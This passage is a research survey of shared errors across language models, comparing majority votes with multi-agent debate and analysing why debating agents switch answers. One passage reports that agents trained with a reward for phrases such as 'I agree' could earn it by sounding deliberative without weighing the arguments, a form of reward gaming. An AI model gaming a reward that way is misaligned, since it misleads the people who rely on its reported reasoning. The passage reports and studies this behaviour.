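The average correlation doesn't determine how accurate a panel's vote will be. Here are two imaginary panels of three models, A, B and C, answering four questions with two options each.

| Question | Wrong in the first panel | Wrong in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

In both panels, each model misses two questions, and each pair of models fails together on exactly one. All the correlations are zero, so the formula gives three effective voters for both panels. Yet the first panel's vote is right on one question and the second panel's on three. Every question is answered correctly by at least one model in the first panel, but all the models in the second miss question 1.

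That last difference matters because a vote can't return an answer that no model gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that if β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, any method that returns one model's answer is right on at most a share 1 − β. The paper also proves that pairwise correlations don't determine β. Its first version reported that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%.

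The ceiling still holds, but those 17 failures turned out to be mistakes in the evaluation. An audit in September 2026, described on the project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), found 16 grading defects and one truncated answer. Some reference answers had a form, such as "x=5", that the grading program could not match to any response. The corrected rate was zero, as it was on several other tests of mathematics, science and programming. One of 67 models may be right by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions. Still, the main obstacle in these tests is knowing which model to trust. There was also little left to gain on the 330 problems, because the best model alone scored 98.8%.

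### Independence or accuracy

Since two models can share an error either because they resemble each other or because both are often wrong, a less correlated partner isn't always a better one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two causes by rearranging the correlation formula. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which two models accept false claims, they both accept a share

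$$b = p_1 p_2 + r\,s_1 s_2$$

of those claims, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ calculated as before. Suppose each model accepts 20% of the false claims. Lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. They compared families using probes, simple classifiers that infer a model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the joint acceptance rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. That rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it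 makes sense to test the particular pair instead of relying on family names.

The same study offers a partial test that needs no answer key. The user asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. But if both say that 61 is larger and deny that it is smaller, their answers are wrong but consistent, so the test can't detect the mistake.

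### Changing the vendor, the role or the language

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains why separate organisations may provide little independence. Two companies can have different staff, managers and budgets and still license the same model or train on the same public text. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure, software tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard against which they check. Switching to another vendor's model changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestry, but usually leaves much of the training data in common. Giving the same model a new role changes little besides its instructions. Ghanem's larger claim, that models which write, defend and attack software will fail together across all three roles, is still a hypothesis.

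People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written independently to one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The realistic aim is therefore to reduce the correlation rather than eliminate it, and several experiments have done so.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose panels by how differently their members write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to measure the distance between models. Two texts with a similar structure compress better together than two unrelated ones. After they removed the effects of length and character frequency, greater distance modestly predicted fewer shared mistakes on ten other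 benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Differences in the meaning of the answers didn't predict fewer shared mistakes once they held this distance fixed.

Tieman and Markou then compared the 200 most diverse five-model panels with panels of equally accurate models. They measured diversity without an answer key. Under a majority vote, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, a reduction of about a tenth, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. The remaining questions had no majority. When Tieman and Markou required four matching votes instead of three, the diverse panels left more questions unanswered but were no more accurate on those they answered.

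Mixing models also brought a modest gain on numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small and medium-sized models for quantities they could only estimate roughly, and measured the errors in powers of ten. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for two answers from different models. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team made only of the most accurate model. The models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and averaging can't remove an error that all of them make in the same direction.

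In the same experiment, the researchers also tried simpler ways to add variety. Raising the temperature changed a team's error by about 1% at most. Giving each of five agents a different template for breaking down the problem, which is close to assigning roles, reduced the error by 4.6%, but that could be chance given how many variations they tested.

A more radical change is to make one model express the same idea in two ways. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model translate programming tasks into precise logical descriptions. In one example, the program had to find the last place where a list of numbers decreases, and return −1 if there is none. Eight of 30 samples wrongly allowed −1 for every list, while only five were fully correct, so a vote chose the wrong description. Dai and colleagues built two artificial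 languages with incompatible structures, and accepted a description only if a program could prove that the versions in both languages were equivalent. The share of accepted descriptions that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best alternative on one set of tasks, and 42.9% higher on another. The gain depended on the languages having incompatible structures. The method works only when a program can check whether the two versions are equivalent, which excludes most ordinary questions. In a case study, a mismatch between the versions also revealed that the task itself was ambiguous.

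### Why stronger models may err alike

Nobody has shown why errors become more similar as models improve. The difficulty of the questions seems to explain little of the trend, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. They found a stronger trend in models trained to follow instructions, and their results suggest that using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent it. They also cite research finding that the internal representations of different models converge as they become more capable. Tieman and Markou suspect that the causes are common training data, similar methods, and perhaps models learning from one another's outputs. To establish the cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the others without making it worse.

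Faulty answer keys can also produce such a trend. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 1% of questions, and two models otherwise make independent mistakes. If each model misses 20% of the sound questions, their measured correlation is about 0.04. If they improve until they miss only 1%, it rises to about 0.50, because half of their counted mistakes are now correct answers that the key rejects. The models in the 2025 studies were much less accurate than that, so faulty keys probably explain little of those studies' results. But they are a serious concern when today's strongest models take tests on which they get nearly everything right, as the audit of the 67 models illustrates.

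If the trend is real, a panel of the strongest models will make fewer mistakes but catch a smaller share of those it makes. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors correlate at *r* = 0.3, both are wrong on about 9% of questions, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 44% of the time. Two stronger models that are each wrong 5% of the time, with *r* = 0.6, are both wrong on only about 3% of questions, so they are clearly the better choice for accuracy. But when one of them is wrong, the other is also wrong 62% of the time. A weaker model that makes different mistakes might object more often on those questions. The strong models would usually outvote it, so the user would have to see its objection separately and check the reasons.

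## Multi-agent debate and whether it beats a vote

A vote discards the reasoning behind a minority answer, such as the line 175 − 35 = 140 in the gem problem. Multi-agent debate copies that reasoning into the other agents' contexts before the vote, so a good argument for a minority answer could lead other agents to switch to it. But a debate also produces several answers per agent, and extra answers improve a vote too, so a fair test compares a debate with a vote over the same number of answers. In the largest test of this kind, debate did no better than the vote.

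### The protocol and its variants

The two-agent debate over the gem problem followed the standard form, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. With more agents, each agent reads all the others' full answers before writing a new answer. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, but the final vote counts only the three from the last round.

Du and colleagues found that prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, though the agents still almost always ended up agreeing. When the agents wrote biographies of computer scientists, they tended to drop the facts they disagreed on. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 73.8%, but readers of the final biographies couldn't tell which facts had been in dispute.

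Early results favored debate. With three agents and two rounds of debate, the ChatGPT model of the time got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote. On school word problems the scores were 85.0% and 81.0%, each with a margin of error of nearly four points. The tests of factual accuracy didn't compare debate with a vote. These results started the field, but they are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models.

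Liang and colleagues, also in 2023, tried to prevent what they called *degeneration of thought*, in which a model that has become confident of an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect, even if the answer is wrong. In their method, one agent defends an answer, a second is told to disagree, and a judge picks the final answer. This guarantees disagreement but, as with any devil's advocate, doesn't guarantee that the disagreement is sincere.

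Other variants change which answers each agent sees, or how much each agent's vote counts. In ReConcile, Chen, Saha and Bansal have different models discuss a question, each giving an answer, an explanation and a confidence score. The final vote is weighted by confidence, so one vote for 595 at 95% confidence can beat two votes for 805 at 50% and 40%. In a *sparse* debate, each agent sees the answers of only some of the others, which saves tokens. In a *centralised* debate, one agent collects all the answers and writes the update.

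*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five debate methods with a single agent that reasons step by step, using four models and nine benchmarks. Each debate used about six model calls per question. No method was significantly better than the single agent in more than 14% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The method with assigned opposition was never significantly better, and it was significantly worse in 78% of them. The prompts may partly explain this, because the debate methods kept their original ones. Just asking GPT-4o-mini to think step by step raised its score on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, from 65.3% to 80.7%.

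### Fifteen answers against five

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of debate's benefit comes from the exchange and how much from having several answers. They had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. They took a vote on these first answers, then had the copies debate and took a second vote. The table gives average accuracy after two rounds of debate.

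| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, everyone sees everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Sparse debate | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised debate | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote did best with both models, although it used five answers and the full debate used fifteen. Extending the debate to five rounds and thirty answers lowered Qwen's average to 70.5%.

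In the Qwen results, the whole gap between the vote and the debate comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%, which is worse than a single agent. Without arithmetic, the averages are 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the debate. With Llama, the vote stays ahead by about two points even without arithmetic. These results suggest that debate gained nothing from ten extra answers and sometimes made accuracy much worse.

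### A debate in which only numbers count

Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an agent's belief is a list of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. In each round, for every answer the agent reads, it adds one to that answer's count.

Suppose the agent reads five answers, each of them right with probability 0.6. On average three are right and two are wrong, which makes the counts (6, 4) and leaves the probability of a right answer at 0.6. If all five are right, the counts become (8, 2) and the probability rises to 0.8, and if all five are wrong, the counts become (3, 7) and it falls to 0.3. The probability rises in 34% of debates, falls in 32% and stays the same in the rest. Its average over all debates is exactly 0.6.

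In general, if the agent has *s* units of belief, a probability *p* of being right, and reads *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*, the expected new probability is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{sp + np}{s + n} = p$$

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The result assumes that the answers an agent reads are, on average, right as often as its own, which is natural for copies of one model.

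Debate can make the vote less accurate even when each agent's average stays the same. In the example, a vote over the five first answers is right with probability 0.683. After the exchange, all five agents have read the same answers, so their beliefs have moved together. This makes the voters more alike and lowers the probability that a vote over their new answers is right to about 0.667. The debate has used ten answers by then, while a vote over nine independent answers would be right with probability 0.733.

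The model counts every answer as one vote, whatever argument comes with it, which is its weak point. An agent that points to the word "fewer" should outweigh four that misread it, but in the model it can't. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on the model in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, but concede that it reduces belief updates to simple counting. The theorem therefore describes agents that respond only to how many others give each answer, and doesn't prove that debate can't help. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round. This fits the model, but it could also happen if good and bad arguments persuaded agents equally often.

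The theory suggests that debate needs a push towards the truth, and Choi and colleagues tried two ways of giving it one. In the first, an oracle that knows the answer key freezes an agent as soon as it gives the right answer. This raised Qwen's average in five-round debates from 70.8% to 82.9%. But we can learn little about debate from this result, because an agent that guessed at random among four options would be right at least once in six attempts 82% of the time, and the oracle would then freeze it on the right answer.

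The second way uses the majority answer instead of an answer key. Under one rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority; under the other, it adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both rules raised Qwen's average in two-round debates from about 73% to 76%. But they work by making the debate follow an early vote, and neither beat the plain vote's 76.9%.

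### Shared misconceptions

Majorities tend to grow whether they are right or wrong, so the average probability of being right can stay flat while individual probabilities move a lot in opposite directions. The agent with counts (3, 2) starts with a 0.6 probability of being right, which falls to 0.5 if it reads two right answers and three wrong ones, and rises to 0.7 if it reads four right and one wrong.

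Estornell and Liu described the harmful half of this in 2024. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, restate their analysis, in which each agent weighs a few underlying ideas, such as a right reading θ* and a misreading θ′ of a question. If the agent judges every answer $z_j$ by how likely it would be under each reading, its odds change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\theta' \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)}{P(\theta^* \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)} = \frac{P(\theta')}{P(\theta^*)} \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{P(z_j \mid \theta')}{P(z_j \mid \theta^*)}$$

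Suppose an agent is undecided about whether "fewer" in the gem problem really means "more". It treats the answer 805 as four times as likely if "fewer" means "more", and the answer 595 as four times as likely if it doesn't. After reading 805 twice and 595 once, its odds are 4 × 4 / 4, or 4 to 1, in favour of the misreading. Each further 805 multiplies those odds by four.

Identical answers from copies of one model probably have a single cause, so it is a mistake to count each one as new evidence. Estornell and Liu's remedy includes removing near-duplicate answers before the agents read them. With one 805 and one 595 left, the agent in the example would be undecided again and would have to look at the arguments. But a correct majority would lose its weight too.

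### Nine answers against nine

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with a majority vote over the same number of answers. They tested 23 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 109 billion parameters. In each debate, three copies of a model gave three answers each, while the vote used nine independent answers from the same model. Every task except the biographies had 100 questions.

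| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Average of these four | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% | 81.9% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% | 51.8% |

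Debate clearly beat a single agent on three of the four question sets, as Du and colleagues had found. It didn't beat a majority vote over nine independent answers on any of them by more than chance would explain, and it lost by 2.3 points on common-sense questions. The biography figures are harder to interpret because biographies can't be put to a majority vote. Instead, the judges pooled the claims from nine independent drafts and compared their accuracy with that of the debate's three final drafts.

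With equal numbers of answers, the debates and votes generated about the same amount of text, but debating agents also had to read one another's answers in every round. Including that reading, a debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as a vote and took 1.6 times as long.

Most of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of different models, accuracy was 84.6% after the first answers, 87.2% after one exchange and 87.0% after four. Each exchange requires three more answers, so even the first gain might have come from sampling more.

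The agents corrected one another more often than they misled one another, with 7.6% of answers across all agents and problems changing from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. This is better than the counting model predicts, but it doesn't show that the agents' arguments caused the improvement. If every agent in the earlier example copied the majority of five, each agent's accuracy would also rise, from 60% to 68%. Distinguishing persuasion from copying requires experiments on why agents switch.

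### When the software cuts off one side

The first results understated how well debate did, because five of the 23 models ran out of space in their context windows. A *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, and the people running the model can set it lower to save memory. These five models write very long chains of reasoning, and in a debate each agent's window also has to hold the other agents' answers. When their windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens filled up, the agents returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong.

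In one set of comparisons, this put debate 1.84 points behind the vote. When Ferreira and colleagues repeated the affected runs with a window of about 131,000 tokens, the difference shrank to 0.06 points. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 24% to 82%. Someone who saw only the original scores might have concluded that the agents had persuaded one another to abandon right answers.

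A different limit had the opposite effect, at first making debate seem to lead the vote by 3.2 points on the same science questions. The software had wrongly limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of reasoning per answer. Independent samples often hit that limit before reaching an answer, while agents in later rounds could finish sooner by building on what the others had written. With the proper limit of 40,960 tokens, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

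These errors are as large as most of the reported effects of debate, whether positive or negative. Any comparison that uses reasoning models should therefore include the number of empty or unfinished answers.

### Personas and mixed teams

Ferreira and colleagues tried to make copies of one model less alike by giving each copy a different persona, but these teams averaged 81.9%, compared with 84.4% for plain debate. The researchers wrote 50 unconventional personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans and a Soviet-era bureaucrat. For each model, they picked the three whose descriptions differed most in the model's internal representation.

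Playing a role at all seems to lower accuracy, even when the characters are similar. To test whether the differences between characters were to blame, the researchers built eleven teams for each model, ranging from three nearly identical personas to the three most different ones. The nearly identical personas lowered accuracy the most, by 4.3 points on school word problems, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on common sense. On academic questions, the most varied team scored 2.9 points higher than the least varied. Stronger models lost less accuracy, and the largest model in the study even beat its matched vote on two tasks when it used varied personas.

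More varied personas also didn't make the agents' first answers differ more. They changed how the agents wrote, but apparently not what they concluded.

Personas that suit the task may do better. Choi and colleagues gave agents professional roles, including a doctor for medical questions, on which full debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%. But on school mathematics, a team that included a mathematician and a lawyer scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% by debating.

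Using different models adds more variety. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. The debates averaged 88.4% accuracy and the votes 89.4%. Debate won only 83 of 320 comparisons, though many of the others were ties. A second set of questions gave almost the same difference in average accuracy. Giving the more accurate models more weight in the vote increased the vote's lead.

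There were exceptions. Teams of only strong models scored 0.4 points higher by debating. Teams of four models plus a duplicate of the weakest gained 2.8 points from debate on academic questions, but not on the other tasks. A few small wins are unsurprising with so many comparisons. Still, the result for strong teams is worth following up, because none of these tests includes a current frontier model.

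On knowledge questions, some weak and middling teams of models beat their best member by ten points or more after a debate. But in those cases, the same teams gained more by voting, an average of 16.4 points compared with 13.5 for debate. The gain came from using different models, and the discussion added nothing to it.

### Confidence, memory and training

Several researchers accept that plain debate is disappointing and try to improve it. Zhu and colleagues start from more varied answers and train agents to state how confident they are. Jin and colleagues give agents a memory of earlier debates. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own conflicting answers. All three report that their debates beat a majority vote, but the comparisons aren't equally fair.

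| Study | Answers in the debate | Answers in the vote | What only the debate gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, two exchanges | 15 | 5 | Nothing |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 9 | 9 | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 | 5 | Nothing, as the same trained model votes |
| Zhu and colleagues | 25, or 30 with a varied start | 5 | Training in the use of confidence |
| Jin and colleagues | Up to 9 | 9 | Past debates with known outcomes |

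Only Jin and colleagues compare debate with a vote that uses the same number of answers. Each of their agents can look up earlier debates that resemble the current one. When most agents agree, the system looks for more varied cases, including some in which the group was wrong. It also labels each agent's answer as high or low confidence, based on how often that agent's similar answers were right before. The system beat a nine-answer vote with all three models in the main test, by 60.7% to 59.3%, 78.0% to 70.6% and 50.5% to 47.6%.

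But the vote had no access to the memory, which came from hundreds of practice questions with known outcomes. A single agent with the same memory did worse than the full system, but the experiments don't include a vote over nine answers from agents that can all consult the memory. Memory also doesn't eliminate shared misconceptions. On economics questions where most Qwen2.5-7B agents started out wrong, it raised final accuracy only from 18% to 29%.

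Plain debate did unusually well in the same study. With Qwen3-8B, debate without memory scored 77.1%, compared with 70.6% for nine votes. Most of the lead came from mathematics, at 82.1% against 67.1%, and from engineering. However, Jin and colleagues limited every answer to 6,144 tokens, and Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model, so unfinished answers may have lowered the vote's score, as they did in the science test by Ferreira and colleagues. On economics the two methods scored about the same, but debate used less than half as many tokens because it stopped as soon as the agents agreed. A vote can also save samples by stopping once enough answers agree.

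Liu and colleagues add *private critique* to the counting model, meaning the agent's own judgement of the arguments it has read. The earlier agent with counts (3, 2) reads five answers, which add three right and two wrong units on average, and then adds two units of its own. If an average of 1.6 of those two go to the right answer, its expected probability of being right is (3 + 3 + 1.6)/12, or about 0.633. If only 1.2 do, the critique is no better than what the agent already believed, and the probability stays at 0.6.

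One training method tries to improve how a model critiques answers in a debate. The model answers a mathematics problem eight times. The program then puts two of those answers into a new context and rewards the model if it reaches the right answer. The more successful version uses the most common and second most common answers. Qwen3-8B with ordinary training on the same problems averaged 54.2% in a vote over five answers and 53.6% after a debate. With the new training, it averaged 56.7% in the vote and 61.6% after the debate.

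This is good evidence that models can learn to get more out of other agents' answers, but it doesn't yet show that debate beats voting, because the debate used twice as many answers as the vote. A larger vote by the same trained model, with 32 answers on three of the four test sets and four on the easiest, reached 65.0%. A ten-answer vote would presumably score between 56.7% and 65.0%, which could be above or below the debate's score.

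The comparison by Zhu and colleagues is the least even. Their program samples ten answers and starts the debate with five, chosen to include as many different conclusions as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91%. But it also discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of the ten answers are 595 and the others are 805, 665 and 280, only two of the five starting answers are 595. Cutting the majority's share from 70% to 40% in this way helps if the majority is wrong, but hurts otherwise.

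In the second part of the method, each agent gives its answer a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the agents are trained to score themselves accurately and to use one another's scores. In the counting model, a confident answer then adds more than a less confident one. If three right answers add 0.8 units each and two wrong ones add 0.4 each, the agent with counts (3, 2) moves to (5.4, 2.8), and its probability of being right rises from 0.6 to 0.66. This works only if right answers come with more confidence than wrong ones.

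With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 33.5% for a five-answer vote, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.2% compared with 29.0%. The debates used up to six times as many answers as the votes, and the debating agents had extra training.

During that training, some agents stopped discussing the other answers and wrote only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree", "but I think" and "skeptical". An agent can earn that reward by sounding as if it has considered the other agents' arguments, even if those arguments didn't affect its answer.

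## Why agents change their answers in a debate

An agent that switches from 805 to 595 in the gem problem may have been persuaded, may only have followed the majority, or may have changed its answer just because the program asked again. Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish these cases. Experiments that remove parts of the debate can roughly separate them, and their results show a good deal of each.

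### How many answers change with nobody to follow

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: seeing nothing from the other copies, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

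Agents changed 37% of their answers when they saw nothing from the other agents, 47% when they saw the others' answers, and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. Many of the changes in a debate would therefore have happened without one. The rate without input from other agents ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, and it also depends on the prompt. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider.

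The table shows the results of these changes. The second row includes only agents that had kept their answer when they saw nothing from the other agents. The third row includes only those that had also kept it after seeing the others' answers.

| What it took to change the answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second attempt alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
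| Seeing the others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasoning too | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Hao and colleagues call the second row *strict conformity*. It covers 29.3% of the agents that had kept their answer on their own. In the third row, the agents that needed an argument to change their minds were slightly more likely to lose a right answer than to gain one. This seems to count against the value of reasoning, but these agents had already kept their answers after seeing the others' bare answers, so the easier errors may already have been corrected.

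"Conformity" is also a harsh word for some of these changes. If four copies of a model answer 595 and a fifth answers 805, that is some evidence that the fifth made a mistake, even if none of them gives an argument. After an adjustment for how many peers backed each agent's first answer, wrong agents with at least one correct peer adopted the right answer 33% of the time, while right agents adopted a wrong one 24% of the time. However, about half of the wrong agents that stuck to their answer on their own had no correct peer to follow. The number of correct peers also mattered. When the researchers chose the four peers' answers, agents ended up right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

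### Deciding before reasoning

Agents in a debate usually explain why they changed their minds, but they may write the explanation after the decision. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with three small open models and 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. Three copies of a model debated each question for three rounds. In a control condition called *reflection*, the same agents answered the same questions for three rounds without seeing one another's responses.

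For each response in which an agent had changed its answer, the researchers deleted the agent's reasoning and made it answer immediately after reading the prompt. If this forced answer matches the answer it had changed to, the agent had probably decided before it wrote any reasoning.

| Model | Already decided, debate | Already decided, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
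| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of the changes, the debating agent had already settled on its new answer when it started discussing the arguments. The reflecting agents that changed their answers had usually not settled on the new one, so the method doesn't simply make agents look decided.

Two further controls on Qwen were less conclusive. Replacing the deleted reasoning with neutral filler left the gap between debate and reflection at 47 percentage points, so the length of the text didn't matter. Replacing it with the model's reasoning about a different question shrank the gap to 4.6 points. Batra and colleagues conclude that reasoning-like text alone doesn't preserve the effect. But most of the shrinkage came from the reflection rate, which rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while the debate rate fell only to 52.6%. It isn't clear why irrelevant reasoning made reflecting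 agents look more decided.

An agent that decides early may still decide well, since reading 175 − 35 = 140 may be enough to show it its mistake. To find out what changed agents' answers, one experiment gave them either their peers' final answers alone or their peers' reasoning without the final line. On Qwen, a bare answer multiplied the odds that an agent would choose the peer's answer over its own by about 1.8 (0.59 logits), while the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7 (1.31 logits). Measured in logits, the reasoning had more than twice the effect. Some of that effect may still come from the answer, since reasoning usually makes the answer clear even without the last line.

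Reasoning can also persuade agents of something false. Hao and colleagues gave agents a single peer with a wrong answer and varied how the peer presented it. The table shows how often the agents adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
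| General text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates are much higher than in an ordinary debate because the researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The differences between the rows are therefore more useful than the rates themselves. All three models gave in most often to wrong reasoning that addressed the question, so they evidently respond to the content of an argument. But they don't necessarily judge it well, since GPT-4o gave in more often to text with no real argument than to a bare answer.

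### Who wrote the answer

A debate prompt normally tells each agent which earlier answer is its own and which come from other agents. Batra and colleagues swapped these labels without changing the answers. Labelling a peer's text as the agent's own moved the agent towards that text by 0.75 to 1.30 logits, depending on the model. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had about a fortieth of that effect.

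The description of a peer also affected how much it persuaded agents. Changing its stated track record from poor to strong increased its influence by 0.56 logits on Qwen, 0.88 on Llama and 1.91 on Gemma. Changing the peer from an ordinary member of the public to a tenured professor increased it by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79 respectively. A professor with a poor record persuaded agents less than a peer with no description. Favoring record over title is sensible, because a good record is a better reason to trust somebody. But the agents had no way to check the record, so anyone who writes such descriptions into a prompt can decide in advance whose answers will have more influence.

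The simplest remedy is to remove the names. The researchers who proposed the counting model of debate extended it for this purpose. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, looked at cases where an agent and its single peer had given different answers. *Conformity* is the probability that the agent then adopts the peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is the probability that it repeats its own. If the agent starts with $b_{\text{own}}$ units of belief in its own answer and $b_{\text{peer}}$ in the peer's, and reading the two answers adds $w_{\text{own}}$ and $w_{\text{peer}}$, then

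$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(b_{\text{peer}} - b_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{B}$$

where *B* is the total number of units after reading. Suppose an agent has three units for 595, its own answer, and two for 805, the peer's. If each answer it reads adds one unit, the counts become 4 and 3, and the agent switches with probability 3/7, or 43%. If the word "peer" makes the other answer count three times as much, the counts become 4 and 5, and the probability rises to 56% although the peer has said nothing new.

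When the agents are copies of one model, their differences in belief should cancel out over many questions. Any remaining gap between how often an agent adopts its peer's answer and how often it keeps its own therefore comes from the labels showing whose answer is whose. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer to medical questions 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2%. Without labels, it adopted its peer's answer 51.2% of the time and kept its own 48.8%. Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels shifted agents toward the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations.

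Hiding the labels made agents less likely to change their answers, especially when those answers were right. In the same medical test, agents with the right answer were 64.3% less likely to give it up to a wrong peer, while agents with a wrong answer were only 14.9% less likely to accept a correction. That is a good result for deleting a few words from a prompt, and most of the other combinations showed the same pattern. However, an anonymous debate still shows an agent how many others disagree with it, so it can't remove the pressure to agree with a majority.

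In the first study, swapped labels made agents favour the text marked as their own, while in the second, the labels usually made them favour the peer's. The choice of models can't fully explain this difference, because Llama-3.1-8B leaned in opposite directions in the two studies. It might be partly because the first study measured an immediate, forced answer and the second measured one that agents wrote after reasoning. In both studies, the same answer gained or lost influence because of a label unrelated to whether it was right.

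### Unanimous and wrong

These individual changes increase agreement within a group more than they increase its accuracy. In the three-round debates of Batra and colleagues, for Qwen and Gemma, a vote on the final answers was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers. Llama's gain of 0.5 points could be due to chance. These figures exclude questions with unreadable answers. Such answers were most common in the first round, so including them would have inflated the gain to about three points.

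With all three models, debate produced more unanimous wrong answers than reflection did. Their share was 3.1 percentage points higher for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Qwen's debates ended in a wrong majority on 10.8% of the questions and in a unanimous wrong answer on 9.8%, so someone who used disagreement among the final answers as a warning would have missed about nine in ten of those errors. When Qwen's first majority was wrong, all three agents gave that same wrong answer at the end 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% after reflection.

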